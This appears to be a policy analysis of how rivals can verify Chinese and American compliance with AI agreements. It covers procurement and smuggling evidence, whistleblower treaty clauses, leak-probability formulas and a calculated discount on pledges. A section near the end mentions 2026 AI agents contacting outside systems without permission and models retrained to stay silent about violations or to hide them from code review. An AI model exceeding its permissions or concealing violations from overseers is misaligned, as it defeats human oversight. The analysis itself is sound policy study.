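Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion calculations a second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or a sixth in the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both rates are believable, so the figures are consistent. But outsiders can check only the parameter count themselves and have to take DeepSeek's word for the tokens and the hours. The calculation would also give the same result if the company had secretly trained a second, larger model.

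Public procurement notices show some of what the Chinese army buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed more than 2,800 award notices for AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. A notice can name a supplier and describe a system, but secret purchases don't appear, and no contract would show whether an officer approves each strike. Washington can therefore use such notices to decide where to look, but not to verify that Beijing is complying with the Shenzhen understanding on human control.

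Satellite images show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply, from which analysts can estimate how many chips it might hold. They can't show whose model is running there, and the data centre may not be in China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American export law covers the sale of those chips but not renting time on them from abroad.

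Foreign court cases are another source of information. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. The charges are unproven, but an indictment gives dates, quantities and methods that no Chinese buyer would publish. American openness can expose Chinese conduct too, at least when the goods or the money pass through the United States. Such smuggling breaks American law rather than Chinese law, so it doesn't show that Beijing has lost control unless the buyers were also ignoring instructions to use Chinese chips.

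Chinese journalists can report some AI problems. Wang says that job losses and scams appear in public debate, especially when writers present them as questions of responsible governance. But censors have removed articles in which writers called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". They also deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised state surveillance, and suspended her account. Awkward facts about companies seem safer to publish. For example, Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend.

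### Moonshot's rented servers

Some information about Chinese AI does therefore surface from inside China. On November 10, 2026, Bloomberg reported on documents filed with regulators in Beijing and publicly available online. According to the documents, Moonshot signed a contract in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300, the most powerful AI chip on the market. The documents listed the servers' value as 432 million yuan, about $65 million, and their location as China, where American rules forbid their sale without a licence. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* says it was unclear whether anyone had obtained a licence.

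Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy. Moonshot's name disappeared from them after Bloomberg asked the company for comment. Outsiders can't tell whether someone corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassing fact.

The lag was only about three months, as short as for the American incidents of 2026. The contract was too small for a rival to expect to detect it by satellite. If each server held the usual eight chips, Moonshot was renting 256, an eighth of the number DeepSeek used for V3, although the newer chips are far faster. But whoever filed the documents had no obvious reason to hide the deal from Chinese officials, since the law at risk was American. A company breaking a Chinese pledge would have good reason to keep the contract out of public files. Other companies will have noticed what happened to Moonshot, so the next such document may be less informative.

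Chinese AI workers have spoken up as well. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that one of Huawei's Pangu models closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen. The group had compared statistical patterns in the two models' published weights and found a correlation of 0.927, though a high correlation doesn't prove copying. Reuters reported that Huawei's laboratory denied copying Qwen. Within days, someone who claimed to work on Pangu posted a long account on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, alleging that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity.

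Still, this is close to what the exposure argument predicts: an insider with a grievance, a public accusation and technical evidence that others could examine. But the author accused company managers of cheating a domestic competitor. No AI worker still in China has published a similar account of the government secretly breaking a promise to another country, and such an account would be far more dangerous to write.

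### If Beijing can control its companies

If Beijing can make its companies obey, as the command argument assumes, a breach by one of them looks like government policy, but if it can't, the pledge covers less than Beijing claims.

Let *s* be the chance that the state cheats during a given period, and *e* the chance of company evasion when the state is not cheating. A rival that learns of a breach and has no other evidence should put the chance that the state was behind it at *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*). The figures below are invented, with *s* at 10% in both columns.

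| | Strong command, *e* = 2% | Weak command, *e* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 12% | 37% |
| Chance that the state was behind a known breach | 85% | 27% |

Strong state control over companies makes a breach less likely, but a breach that does occur is much stronger evidence against the state. The formula assumes that rivals are equally likely to discover cheating by the state and by a company. If the state hides its cheating better, a discovered breach is somewhat more likely to be the company's than the formula implies. The table also keeps *s* fixed, though a government that can force companies to help may be more tempted to cheat.

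The American advisory of September follows roughly this reasoning when it infers from the scale of the copying that Beijing probably knew about it. Wang also argues that Chinese AI companies "do not operate as independent actors" in the way American ones do. Beijing often encourages this view by presenting itself as firmly in charge, which makes it harder for Beijing to claim that a company acted alone.

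Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001, a state is responsible for a private group's conduct if the group acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in that particular matter. Owning a company or having general power over it is not enough to make the state responsible. But a government can also promise a result. If Beijing pledged that no company under its law would exceed a limit, any company that did so would put Beijing in breach, whoever gave the order. Who gave the order would then matter mainly for how a rival responds.

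A rival can narrow the uncertainty by asking how much control Beijing has over the specific activity. Beijing can easily order a company to remove a feature from an app with 300 million users and check that it has complied. Controlling what engineers send to a foreign server is harder, as the police data suggests. A very large training run probably falls in between, since it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, both of which Chinese officials can trace if they try.

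Beijing's response to a discovered breach would also help show whether the company had evaded state control. An investigation with named companies, published findings and real penalties would make evasion more believable. The CAC's visits to DeepSeek and Moonshot are only modest evidence of this kind, because Beijing was protecting its own secrets. It might pursue a breach less vigorously if only a rival were harmed, which has long been Washington's complaint about Beijing's handling of fentanyl chemicals.

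### What the companies have promised

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close links to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them before release, protect data and computing systems, be more open about safety and support research on the risks of frontier AI. The alliance presented an expanded version in Shanghai in July 2025.

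The Chinese commitments of December 2024 resemble the ones that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul that May, but they leave out an important condition for halting a model's development or release. The Seoul companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Zhipu, the only mainland Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, missed their February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks.

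By Anthropic's account, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had released tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but others can check its count against published documents. The laboratories may also have run tests that they didn't publish. DeepSeek added safety results to its paper on the R1 model when the journal Nature published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

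The most detailed Chinese work has come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, that set "red lines" models should not cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception and help with biological weapons, and reported that none had crossed a red line. Its tests show that Chinese researchers can evaluate companies' models without asking permission, at least when those models are available to the public.

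The industry alliance can't fine a company that breaks its commitments, and no outsider audits all 17 companies. Beijing could make the commitments conditions for registration, as it did with its rules on political content, and foreign researchers could then test the released models. Rivals will have to guess how well Beijing can enforce a limit on frontier training until officials impose one and obeying it hurts a company's business.

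## Whistleblower provisions in proposed AI agreements

An engineer in China who discovered her government breaking an AI pledge would have no safe way to tell anyone, and an American working on a classified programme would not be much better off. Some researchers want agreements to require each government to let its people report breaches to outsiders. If this worked, rivals could get some of the benefits of having breaches exposed from within, even in countries without a free press.

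### Inspection by the people

The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, proposed that ordinary citizens should help inspectors find hidden weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, describes what followed in *Societal Verification* (1993).

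The early proposals differed mainly in how they would get people to talk:

- Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, wanted a revised UN Charter to make reporting compulsory. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to tell a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would set rules for rewards and for asylum for informants and their families, and no country could punish them.
- Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million in 1961. The accused government would pay it and get it back if the information proved false.
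- Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a breach from the inspectors. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation.

Bohn's publicity rule is the cleverest of these, because foreigners can check it without an informant. Under such a rule, *Pravda*'s failure to print the Biological Weapons Convention's ban in 1975 could have been a violation, and any foreigner who read Russian could have seen it fourteen years before Pasechnik defected. It would have been an early reason for suspicion, though not proof that a weapons programme existed.

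Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. He thought that verification that was 90 to 95% effective was good enough for most weapons, but that a few hidden nuclear bombs would let a country blackmail a disarmed world. Citizens would have to catch what the instruments missed. Scientists would also form watchdog organisations to keep a register of experts and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing. This would be harder in AI, where companies already keep much of their best work unpublished.

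He also worried that a government planning a breach might flood the system with false reports to discredit it. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports and investigating each informant before acting. That may be reasonable in Norway, but an informant in a dictatorship would have to trust a foreign office with her name.

### The 1958 poll and the dictatorships it left out

Rotblat's evidence that people would report on their own government came from a 1958 poll in six countries by the American Institute of Public Opinion and its foreign affiliates. In every country, most people favoured a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would report one themselves. Scientists and engineers, who are the most likely to know about a breach, were also the most willing to report one, at 84% compared with 69% of everyone else.

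The 84% figure is easy to overstate. Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of those polled, or 15 people in a sample of 1,000, and telling a pollster that one would be brave carries no risk. All six countries were also democracies. Rotblat suggested repeating the poll in the former Soviet Union and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

He answered the objection that nobody would dare to report in a dictatorship with the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If nearly every other country had joined the treaty and Iraq refused, the others would take this as a sign that it meant to build a bomb, and would respond with sanctions and import controls. If Iraq joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory and a law protecting informants. The inspectors would then need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

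The first half of this reply is persuasive, at least for a country the size of Iraq, because a refusal to join is informative regardless of what Iraqis dare to say. Other governments would find it much harder to isolate China or the United States. The second half assumes that a dictator who passes such a law will let people use it, but an Iraqi scientist would have had to walk past Saddam's police to enter the monitoring office. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would need to be much more vigilant in such countries.

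Democracies also punish these disclosures. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for revealing its nuclear weapons work, and Rotblat cited him among people who had suffered for putting conscience above national law.

### What the AI proposals add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, addresses the practical problem of getting information past a state's police. It describes six ways to check limits on large-scale AI. Three rely on equipment in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage.

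An employee may be on camera all day or using a computer that the state has tampered with, so even an encrypted message could give her away. The paper proposes that AI companies send relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby building that the foreign verifiers have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed.

Inside, the employee would read what her employer had declared about her own work, such as the training code or the division of chips between projects. Representatives of both sides would supervise the computer, but neither side could see the screen. If her team had used 5,000 chips and the company had declared 2,000, she would only have to say that the number was wrong, without needing to know that a breach had occurred.

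A company could keep the people who know about a breach away from these visits. Verifiers might notice missing names from research papers and social media, or test whether a visitor knew what someone in that job ought to know. Impostors might also admit the deception. But Baker and colleagues concede that a government could succeed by dividing the work among loyal people who all lie.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty's whistleblower clause covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments could not dismiss, jail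 or threaten these people or restrict their movements, and any contract that forbade whistleblowing would be void. Retaliation would itself violate the treaty. Governments would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit.

The treaty text doesn't promise whistleblowers money. The accompanying notes mention payment as an option but warn that it may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

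Two other provisions in the draft would weaken this protection. The treaty's technical body must keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing without filtering. Beijing would therefore receive any report that it was cheating, and even with the name removed, the details might point to the few people who could have written it. A whistleblower could avoid this by reporting directly to the American government, since the draft protects reports to any member country.

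The other weakness is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory after a whistleblower's report. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be those two countries. A veto would make the other side very suspicious, but the report would already have raised suspicion.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among eight measures against secret projects. He particularly favors rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that guaranteeing asylum to informants' families might encourage more people to report.

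The commission's scheme works much better against companies that evade the rules than against states that cheat. A regulator can fine a company and give the informant a share, but a government that breaks its own pledge may never pay a fine. Szilard would have made the guilty government pay the reward, but it might refuse. A rival government could fund the reward instead, but the accused government would see this as paying a spy. Any reward may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after somebody has independently confirmed the report.

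### Which provisions need the suspected state's help

| Provision | Can it work without the suspected state's help? |
|---|---|
| Reward from abroad | Yes, if the informant can collect it safely |
| Asylum for informant and family | Yes, if they can get out |
| Anonymous online channel | Partly, since the state can watch or block it |
| Ban on retaliation, void secrecy contracts | No |
| Regular visits to verifiers, formal interviews | No |
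| Publicising the right to report | No, but foreigners can see whether it happens |

The measures that work without the state's help resemble what spy agencies have long offered defectors. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that allowed for up to a hundred defectors and their immediate families a year, and a 1992 law that made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union. A treaty could make such offers better known and more respectable, but they would do little for a Chinese engineer if officials would not let her or her family travel.

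The measures that need the state's help can still be useful when the state withdraws it. If a laboratory's staff visit the verifiers every month and then stop coming, the other government will know within weeks that something has changed. This extends Rotblat's argument about refusing to sign to a government that has already signed.

A secret military project would avoid this problem by using people nobody expects to see at the visits. The visits would therefore work better against a breach inside a known laboratory, including a breach the company has hidden from its own government. A government worried about evasion has its own reason to want such reports, as Beijing did in the CFC-11 case.

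### The chance of a leak

All these provisions try to make each insider more likely to talk. The earlier arithmetic on secrets covered a single period. With *N* insiders, a chance *p* that each talks in any one year, and *t* years, the chance that all of them keep quiet becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>. When *p* is small this is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*pNt*</sup>, so:

chance of exposure = 1 − *e*<sup>−*pNt*</sup>

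The best-known attempt to measure *p* is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have required silence from far too many people. He took three real secrets that American insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

One of the three was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people involved over six years. The formula gives an even chance of exposure when *pNt* is about 0.69, so *p* is roughly 0.69/(30,000 × 6), or 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which involved only 500 people, gave a figure about 60 times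 higher.

The table shows the chance of exposure over five years, using Grimes's low figure and a figure 100 times higher. Two rows use Baker and colleagues' counts of the people developers credited for work on well-known models.

| People who know | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 287 (credited for OpenAI's GPT-4) | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 86% |
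| 1,254 (credited for Google's Gemini) | 2.5% | 92% |

So a secret among a thousand people is either nearly safe or nearly certain to come out, depending on *p*, and nobody knows *p* to within a factor of 100. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 to keep his estimate of *p* low. If only 300 of them knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives the higher value of *p*.

A single waiting time also gives only a rough estimate of a rate, even if the headcount is exact. At the usual 95% confidence level, the six years before PRISM was exposed are consistent with any *p* from about 1/27 of the estimate to five times the estimate.

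Another critic, writing in the online *Reader Comments* (2016) of PLOS ONE, which published the paper, called the input values "completely unsupportable". Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes. In the original graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

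A smaller oddity remains even in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Grimes uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed 1, so his formula can't give a chance of exposure above 63% in the first year, however many people know. For 1,000 people over five years at the higher *p*, his formula gives 81% and the simpler one gives 86%, a difference that hardly matters when *p* itself is so uncertain.

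Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more damaging objection that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. If Grimes used only conspiracies that leaked, his *p* is too high. Grimes had acknowledged this possibility but thought his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset it. He may be right, but there is no way to check. Hagen also points out that a secret may need to last only until the plan has worked, and that people don't always believe a leak. A treaty could help with disbelief, because trained verifiers could question an informant and compare her account with other evidence.

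Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no argument of this kind can rule out a small group that never needs new members. A small team changing targeting software might be such a group.

All three of Grimes's cases are American, but the Soviet germ weapons programme allows a rough check against a dictatorship. Its agency Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and kept its secret for about 16 years. Grimes's method gives a *p* of about 2 in a million if all staff are counted, or 43 in a million if only the 1,000 or so scientists are. That range includes the PRISM figure, so a rival can't use these numbers to work out how much more likely an American is to talk than a Russian was.

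The formula can still show how far whistleblower provisions would have to raise *p*. For an even chance of exposing a secret shared by 300 people within two years, *p* would have to be about 1.2 in 1,000, which is three times the higher figure in the table and nearly 300 times the lower one. A good programme might well triple the number of people who come forward, but any treaty clause seems very unlikely to multiply it by 300 in a police state.

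The 1958 poll at least suggests there is room for improvement. If 84% of scientists reported what they knew, a secret among three of them would almost never last. Fear and loyalty each explain some of the difference between that answer and the tiny rates in the table. A treaty can reduce fear by providing asylum or a private room, but it can do much less about loyalty.

### When AI does the research

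The counts for GPT-4 and Gemini reflect how companies built AI in 2023 and 2024. They leave out many others who might have noticed a breach, such as Microsoft's staff in the case of GPT-4. But AI companies are now trying to automate their own researchers' work, and each job they automate removes a possible whistleblower. Scher expects that a secret project, which now needs both chips and human experts, will eventually need only chips.

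This weakens leaks as a source of information in every country, but democracies would lose the larger advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders in a democracy talk at the higher rate in the table and those in a dictatorship at the lower one. With 1,000 insiders, the chance of exposure over five years is 86% in the democracy and 2% in the dictatorship. With 100, it is 18% and 0.2%, and with ten it is 2% and 0.02%. The democracy is still about 100 times more likely to be exposed, but no rival would rely on a 2% chance. As the number of insiders falls, a rival has less reason to trust a democracy's pledge more than a dictatorship's.

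The true chances could be even lower, because *p* may fall along with *N*. A government can choose ten people carefully, pay them well and watch them closely. Some of the ten would probably be the officials who ordered the breach.

Even with automation, people will still have to build a data centre, wire it, guard it and supply its chips. Baker and colleagues list many more people who would know about a hidden data centre than about the misuse of a known one. An electrician can reveal that a data centre exists but can't tell which model is training inside it. Leaks should therefore remain more useful against secret construction than against secret training in a declared data centre.

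Some forbidden research may not need a large building. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides.

### AI systems that report breaches

If AI systems replace human engineers, perhaps they could also serve as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, requiring developers to train every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. People could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but they would then know about the breach and might report it themselves.

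That safeguard is weak because so few people would need to know. If five engineers could retrain the model, the chance that one of them would talk within five years is about 1%, even at the higher *p*. Running more copies of the model doesn't help either. Human engineers make at least partly separate decisions about whether to speak, but copies of one model have all had the same training, so if somebody has trained it to keep quiet, every copy probably will.

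The model would also need someone to report to. It could not reach an outsider from a sealed military network, though it could from a commercial one. But AI companies have had trouble in 2026 with agents that contacted outside systems without permission, and they may not want to give every agent a permanent way to contact outsiders. A channel that carried only short, fixed-format reports might be an acceptable compromise.

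Rotblat's problem with hoaxes would recur on a much larger scale. If a company's agents handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, the verifiers would receive 100 false alarms a day. A hostile government could stage fake evidence to provoke more false alarms, and a government that had broken the agreement could dismiss a true report as a malfunction.

Scher's proposal for automated code review avoids some of these difficulties. An AI system would read the code at declared laboratories and, to protect trade secrets, tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. If the inspectors chose and controlled the system, the laboratory could not simply retrain it to hide violations. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The review would also miss secret laboratories, which would not submit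 their code.

Having AI systems report violations would probably work best against evasion by companies. A government that wanted to enforce a limit could require companies to train their models to report breaches, receive the reports itself and punish any company that removed the behaviour. This would increase the state's control over companies, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. It would give a rival state very little protection against cheating by the government itself, because a government that ordered a breach could also order the company to train the model not to report it.

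## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to discount a pledge

The whistleblower schemes for AI exist only on paper, so a rival judging a pledge in late 2026 has little evidence except how earlier breaches and accidents came to light. The table compares the main cases. The last two rows are the best recent evidence of how AI companies' failures become public, though neither involves a broken promise to a foreign government.

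| Who cheated or erred | Who found out | Lag | Could the state have stopped it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German army, secret arms work in Russia | A British newspaper, then opposition deputies | 3–5 years | Doubtful before 1926, probably afterwards | The cabinet fell, but the schools ran until 1933 |
| Soviet state, germ weapons | A defector, after years of suspicion | 14.5 years from the treaty's entry into force | Yes, though Gorbachev and Yeltsin both failed to | Private protests, then an admission in 1992 |
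| CIA and Pentagon, germ research of disputed legality | The New York Times | Under 1 to about 4 years | Yes | Same-day acknowledgement, few complaints abroad |
| Chinese foam and chemical makers, CFC-11 | Foreign air sampling, then campaigners | About 5 years | Yes, once it tried | Emissions fell to their old level by 2019 |
| Chinese sellers of fentanyl ingredients | Foreign police and customs | No clear starting date | Disputed | Cooperation that varies with US-China relations |
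| US government, leaving the Iran deal | Everyone, since Trump announced it | None | Yes | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| American AI companies, break-ins of 2026 | A victim, the companies, a newspaper, a prime minister | Days to 4 months | Not with its present powers | Inquiries, and pauses the companies chose |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot, police data sent abroad (alleged) | Anthropic, a competitor | Up to about 4 months | Its rules did not | Officials visited the companies |

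The lag for CFC-11 runs from the start of the rise to the scientists' announcement in May 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) dates the start of the rise to 2013.

### Who found out, and what happened next

The American cases are the only ones in which a country's own institutions did most of the discovering. Elsewhere, the discovery came from a British correspondent, a scientist who fled to Britain, measuring stations in Korea and Japan, or a competitor across the Pacific. This partly fits the exposure argument, although the American secrets were also smaller, and some were accidents with victims who could complain.

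The people who talked often had a grievance. Sunderland, in *Russo-German Military Collaboration, 1922-1933*, a prize-winning student essay from 1960, explains how the Manchester Guardian got its story. The aircraft maker Junkers had lost heavily on its factory near Moscow, which closed in 1925, and could not get compensation. It sent leading members of the Reichstag a detailed memorandum about the arms work in Russia, and the newspaper obtained a copy. Musk's lawsuit, Anthropic's lawsuits and the anonymous complaint about Huawei's model also began with grievances. Ossietzky seems to have acted from conviction, but a rival can't assume that someone like him will expose every secret. The miss rate may therefore depend partly on whether a government compensates contractors such as Junkers.

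Discovery rarely ended a breach that the government wanted. According to Sunderland, the German-Soviet work soon continued on almost the same scale, with more caution and fewer munitions. In January 1927, weeks after the scandal, a German general told the foreign ministry that the flying school at Lipetsk was a private enterprise supported with German funds. Civilian officials therefore knew that the school existed and let it run for years. Moscow likewise kept its biological weapons programme going, although Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Soviet leaders to close it.

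The CFC-11 case went differently because Beijing gained so little from the breach. Rivals' own interests matter too. James Leonard, the American who had negotiated the germ weapons treaty, told Brugger in 2001 that marginal violations don't become big issues "unless they are picked up by some party for rather extraneous reasons". Governments had few such reasons in 2001, and the Allies of 1926 had reasons to ignore violations.

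Any simple rule about regimes has exceptions. State secrets don't always last longer than company secrets, since the foam makers hid their breach for longer than the CIA hid its model bomb. Authoritarian command can also fail, as it did when Gorbachev's own army lied to him about germ weapons.

### Calculating a discount

Eight rows can't supply a rate of cheating, especially when nobody can list the breaches that stayed hidden. They do suggest what a rival has to estimate:

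- *s*, the chance that the government itself cheats during the period;
- *f*, the chance that some company would evade the limit if the state did nothing to control it;
- *c*, the share of that evasion that state command prevents;
- *m*, the miss rate over the same period.

After state control has had its effect, the chance of company evasion is *f*(1 − *c*). The pledge holds only if the government doesn't cheat and no company evades, so the chance of a breach of either kind is:

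*v* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*(1 − *c*))

Now suppose the period passes without any report of a breach. Either there was a breach and everyone missed it, which has a chance of *vm*, or there was no breach, which has a chance of 1 − *v*. The discount is the share of these quiet outcomes in which the pledge is broken:

discount = *vm*/(*vm* + 1 − *v*)

The formula assumes that nobody makes a false report and that breaches by governments and by companies are equally hard to find. It also leaves out the risk that a government openly abandons its promise, as the United States did with Iran.

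The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In both countries, *f* is 30%. In the open country, state command prevents 50% of company evasion, and 30% of breaches stay hidden. In the closed country, state command prevents 90% of company evasion, but 90% of breaches stay hidden.

| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Discount if *s* = 10% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Discount if *s* = 2% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
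| *s* = 10%, and external monitoring catches 80% of breaches | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| *s* = 10%, and the open country hides its own projects better than its companies' breaches | 11.3% | 11.6% |

The first row can be put in whole numbers by taking 1,000 open countries that have all made the same pledge. In 100 of them the government cheats, and in 135 of the other 900 a company evades the limit, for a total of 235 breaches. About 70 of these stay hidden, while 765 countries keep their word. A rival that trusted the roughly 835 countries with no visible breach would be wrong about 8.4% of them. Among 1,000 closed countries there are only 127 breaches, but 114 stay hidden.

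When *s* falls to 2%, the closed country is the safer partner. The order changes near *s* = 4.2%, where both discounts are about 6.4%. Below that point, the closed state's tighter control over its companies matters more than its secrecy. Above it, the secrecy matters more because the government itself cheats more often, and control over companies does nothing to prevent that. The choice between the two arguments therefore depends heavily on how sincere the rival thinks the other government is, and the rival can't observe that sincerity.

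Using the same *s* for both countries probably makes the closed one look more trustworthy than it is. In the earlier inequality, cheating is worthwhile when the gain *G* exceeds (1 − *m*)*L*, where *L* is the loss on discovery. With these miss rates, the open government would cheat only for a gain above 0.7*L*, while the closed one would cheat for any gain above 0.1*L*. If *L* is similar for both, the closed government will find many more breaches worthwhile. If *L* is close to zero, as it was for Weimar Germany, neither government has much to fear from discovery and the difference disappears.

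### Silence as evidence

A quiet period lowers suspicion of the open country much more than suspicion of the closed one. At *s* = 10%, a rival should initially put the chance of a breach at 23.5% for the open country and 12.7% for the closed one, which looks much better because of command. After a quiet period, the open country's figure falls by almost two-thirds, to 8.4%, while the closed country's barely changes.

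A longer silence widens this difference. If a breach that goes undetected for one year has the same chance of going undetected the next, the miss rate over two years is 9% for the open country and 81% for the closed one. The chance that a breach from the first year is still going on undetected would be 2.7% and 10.5%, respectively. The open country's figure is probably too low, because breaches that survive a year of scrutiny are better hidden than average and so more likely to survive another. New breaches can also begin in the second year, and the first year's silence is no evidence about them.

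The miss rate is the hardest input to justify. A rival could calculate it from the number of people who would know and the rate at which insiders talk, but estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 100. The lags in the table are another rough guide, although they come only from cases that somebody discovered.

### What external monitoring adds

If satellites, inspectors or spies catch 80% of breaches, whether or not the press reports them, the open country's miss rate falls from 30% to 6% and the closed country's from 90% to 18%. The discounts fall to 1.8% and 2.6%, and the difference between them shrinks from about three percentage points to less than one. With monitoring this good, a rival would have little need to consider which country had the freer press or the more obedient companies.

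Nobody can yet monitor AI that well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Remote monitoring of chips might help, but Scher and colleagues think current devices probably have weaknesses a chip owner could exploit. Until the technology matures, they expect that verifiers will need either to stay on site continuously or to have the chips kept switched off.

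An average of 80% would also mislead because, as Baker and colleagues note, a government trying to avoid detection would pick the route where it was least likely to be caught. If outsiders caught 95% of hidden data centres but only 20% of forbidden work inside declared ones, a careful cheater would use a declared one. At *s* = 10%, the discounts would then be 6.9% and 9.5%, not far below their starting values.

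The two routes to discovery are also not fully independent. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, American analysts re-examined their satellite images only once newspapers had reported the story. A country that keeps such stories from leaking may therefore weaken external monitoring as well.

### When the secret belongs to the state

The open country's 30% miss rate combines two very different things. Its reporters and courts may be good at finding what companies do and poor at finding what a classified programme does. Suppose the government hides its own projects 70% of the time, while companies hide theirs only 20% of the time. At *s* = 10%, the hidden breaches are then:

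0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 9.7%

Dividing this figure by the sum of itself and the 76.5% chance that the pledge holds gives a discount of 11.3%. The open country has lost nearly all its advantage, and its government is now responsible for almost three-quarters of its hidden breaches. The value of *s* at which the two countries' ranking reverses also rises, from 4.2% to about 6.7%.

For a purely military pledge, such as the Shenzhen understanding on human control, *f* is close to zero and command drops out of the calculation. If the open country hides 70% of its government's breaches and the closed one hides 90%, the discounts at *s* = 10% are 7.2% and 9.1%. Openness still helps a little, but the comparison now depends almost entirely on *s*.

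### Reports, true and false

The formula's assumption that nobody makes a false report is plainly wrong. Write *a* for the chance of a false report during a period when the pledge is being kept. When a report does appear, the chance that it is true is:

*v*(1 − *m*)/(*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*a*)

An open country has more reporters, lawyers and aggrieved employees, so it should have more false reports as well as more true ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 10% in the open country and 2% in the closed one, and that *s* is still 10%. A rival would see a report about the open country in 24% of periods and about the closed one in 3%. The open country is eight times as likely to be accused but less than twice as likely to have broken its pledge, so a count of scandals can mislead badly. A report about the open country is true 68% of the time, compared with 42% for the closed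 one.

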